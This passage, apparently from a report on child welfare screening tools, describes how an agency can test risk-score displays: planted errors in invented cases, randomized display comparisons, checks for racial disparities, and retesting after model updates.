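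To test whether the list of records helps staff catch errors, the agency can plant some in invented cases. For example, it might attach a jail record with the wrong birth year to a father. Half the staff would see the full display, including the list, and the other half would see only the estimate. If the list helps, the first group should catch more of the errors. Some cases should contain no errors, so that staff who query everything don't appear to be good at spotting them. The agency should tell staff about the planted errors afterwards, and should never plant them in a live referral.

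Staff satisfaction with a display is easy to measure but a poor guide to its effect. Participants in Ruback and colleagues' study clearly preferred the full scale but made the same estimates without it. A proper comparison gives the same cases to different workers, with randomly chosen displays, and records each decision, the time it took and the reason for it. To detect a change in the screen-in rate from 50% to 60%, an agency would need about 385 decisions with each display, and more if each worker makes many of them. Few counties have that many staff hours to spare, but several counties with similar tools could run the test together.

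The cases should also vary the family's race, because even a clear display can affect decisions about some families more than others. In Zottola and colleagues' experiment, court staff were more likely to set release conditions for high-risk people than for low-risk people when the person was White, but not when the person was Black.

Two of Allegheny's workers told Kawakami and colleagues they feared that managers would use feedback on decisions to police them. An agency will get more honest answers if it reports test results only for the whole group. If it later tracks real cases, it could count only outcomes within 90 days, as one supervisor suggested, since a child may enter care two years later because a parent has died, which no screener could have foreseen.

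The agency should repeat the tests on the same cases after every model update so that it can compare the results. A new version may use different records, which would make the line about missing information wrong, and staff may keep applying habits they learned from the old one. An update also complicates the timeline of a family's earlier scores that one Allegheny screener asked for. If Leo's estimate rose from 12 of 100 in March to 20 in December and the county changed the model in between, part of the rise may come from the new model. The timeline should mark the model change, or the county should recalculate the March estimate with the new version, using the records as they stood then.
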